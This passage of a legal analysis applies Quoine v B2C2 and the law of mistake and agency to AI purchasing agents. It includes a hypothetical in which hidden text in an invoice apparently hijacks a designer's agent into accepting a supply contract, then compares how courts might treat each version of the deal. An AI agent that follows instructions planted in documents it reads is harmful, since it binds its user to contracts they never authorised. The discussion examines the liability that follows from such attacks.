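The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows how hard it is to apply the law of mistake when no person was present at the deal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the orders that kept trading going on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin, and by 19 April few of these orders were left. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who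 had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally based its prices on other orders. Boonen, the director who designed it, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether in case there were too few orders to use. The market price was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for about 3,093 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on the exchange's rule that a completed order was irreversible.

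Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side is wrong about a fundamental term and the other actually knows it. If the other side should have known but didn't, a court can set the contract aside only if that side acted unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 had watched the trades, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

Four of the five judges considered what the programmer, Boonen, knew when he wrote the program and what he or others running it learned before the trades took place. The test was whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit that. They accepted that he had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2. He emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" at 6:15 the next morning, but the contracts already existed.

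The majority also held that the two customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contracts. It compared them to a buyer who accepts a seller's price because of an outsider's lie. That contract stands if the seller didn't know about the lie and had no part in it. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract, though it lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin in trust for it. The comparison would weaken the case of a designer whose agent had accepted a false invoice as genuine. It is also stricter than the US rule on deception by outsiders, which can protect the buyer until the seller relies on the deal.

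Judge Mance dissented and would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. In his view, any such trader would have seen a fundamental error at once, as Boonen did, and nobody had suggested that cancelling the trades would harm B2C2 or a third party. He pointed out that the same question would arise if someone had hacked Quoine's computer and cut its link to outside prices. He called computers "outworkers, not overlords". He also doubted that Quoine had apparent authority to sell bitcoin that one of the customers didn't own, but the parties had not explored that point.

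Both programs in the case were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. Boonen had chosen the price of 10 himself, so it made some sense to ask why. Nobody chooses in advance each offer that an AI model will make, so a court applying the majority's test would often find no guilty knowledge, however absurd the deal. Mance's test would work better for AI agents because it doesn't depend on what a programmer was thinking months earlier, but it would make traders less sure that a completed deal was final.

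### The supplier's side

The supplier may have turned away other customers or bought materials because of the acceptance. If it had no reason to be suspicious, it has a strong claim to protection, since the designer chose to use the agent and decided what it could access.

The supplier may also prefer to leave the contract. If the agent had no authority, the supplier can withdraw at any time before the designer ratifies, and a later ratification has no effect. Suppose the supplier hears of the attack on Wednesday and withdraws on Thursday. If the market price rises to $30 on Friday, the designer can't then ratify the contract to get materials for $12. Even if the supplier hadn't withdrawn, a large enough price rise might make it unfair to let the designer ratify. Without this protection, users could wait to see whether a disputed contract became profitable.

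A supplier that wants to enforce the contract normally has to prove that the acceptance was the designer's. It can use the sending address, earlier orders and any agreed security check. A designer who blames an attacker should expect the supplier to ask for:

- the invoice with the hidden text, and the transcript entry that connects it to the acceptance
- the time when the designer discovered the attack, and the time when they revoked access
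- a list of the agent's earlier orders that the designer had approved
- confirmation that the designer hasn't used any of the goods

The designer doesn't have to supply any of this outside a lawsuit, but refusing makes its story look weaker. Under the US law on sales of goods, a supplier with reasonable doubts about whether the designer will perform can also make a written demand for adequate assurance. While it waits, it can suspend deliveries if that is commercially reasonable. If the designer gives no assurance within a reasonable time, at most 30 days, the supplier can treat the contract as repudiated. This rule applies only if there is a valid contract, so the designer should respond by disputing the contract, not by promising to perform.

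### Three versions of the supply contract

Suppose first that the agent accepted on Tuesday at 10:15, more than a day before the designer noticed anything, at $12 a unit. A price that favours the buyer gives the supplier no reason to suspect that the agent was hijacked. If the agent had often ordered from this supplier and the supplier bought materials on Tuesday afternoon, the designer would probably have to honour the contract or negotiate a way out. If this was their first contact and the supplier had done nothing by the time the warning arrived on Wednesday, the designer would have a good chance of getting out of the contract.

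If the agent had instead accepted on Wednesday at 14:40, after the designer revoked access but while its last token still worked, the revocation would not have changed its actual authority, because it never had any to follow the attacker's instructions. If the agent had been finishing a purchase the designer had asked for, the revocation would have ended its actual authority to do so. In either case, a regular supplier that hadn't heard of the revocation could still rely on apparent authority. But if the designer had emailed notice to the supplier's order address at 14:20, it would have arrived before the acceptance, and the supplier could hardly claim to have relied on the agent's authority, even if nobody read the email until 16:00.

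Finally, suppose the agent accepted on Tuesday at $240 a unit, when the supplier normally charged $24. The year's supply would cost $288,000 instead of $28,800. As in *Quoine*, the price was a fallback that the supplier's software used when it couldn't read the current price. No person at the supplier saw the order until the next day.

| Approach | What a court would ask | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
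| US law of mistake | Did the supplier have reason to know of a mistake, or would enforcement be unconscionable? | The designer can cancel, unless the court decides that users bear the risk of their agents' errors |
| UNCITRAL's Article 8 | Could the designer reasonably have expected this contract, and should the supplier have known that they didn't? | The supplier can't rely on the acceptance, if the court looks at what a reasonable supplier would have known |
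| Majority in *Quoine* | Did the people who programmed or ran the supplier's software set the price to exploit mistakes? | The contract stands if they only wanted to keep the software working |
| Mance's dissent | Would a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances have seen a fundamental error? | The designer can cancel, provided this wouldn't unfairly harm the supplier or anyone else |

The majority's approach would give a different result if an employee of the supplier had noticed the faulty price on Monday and left the software running, hoping somebody would accept that price.
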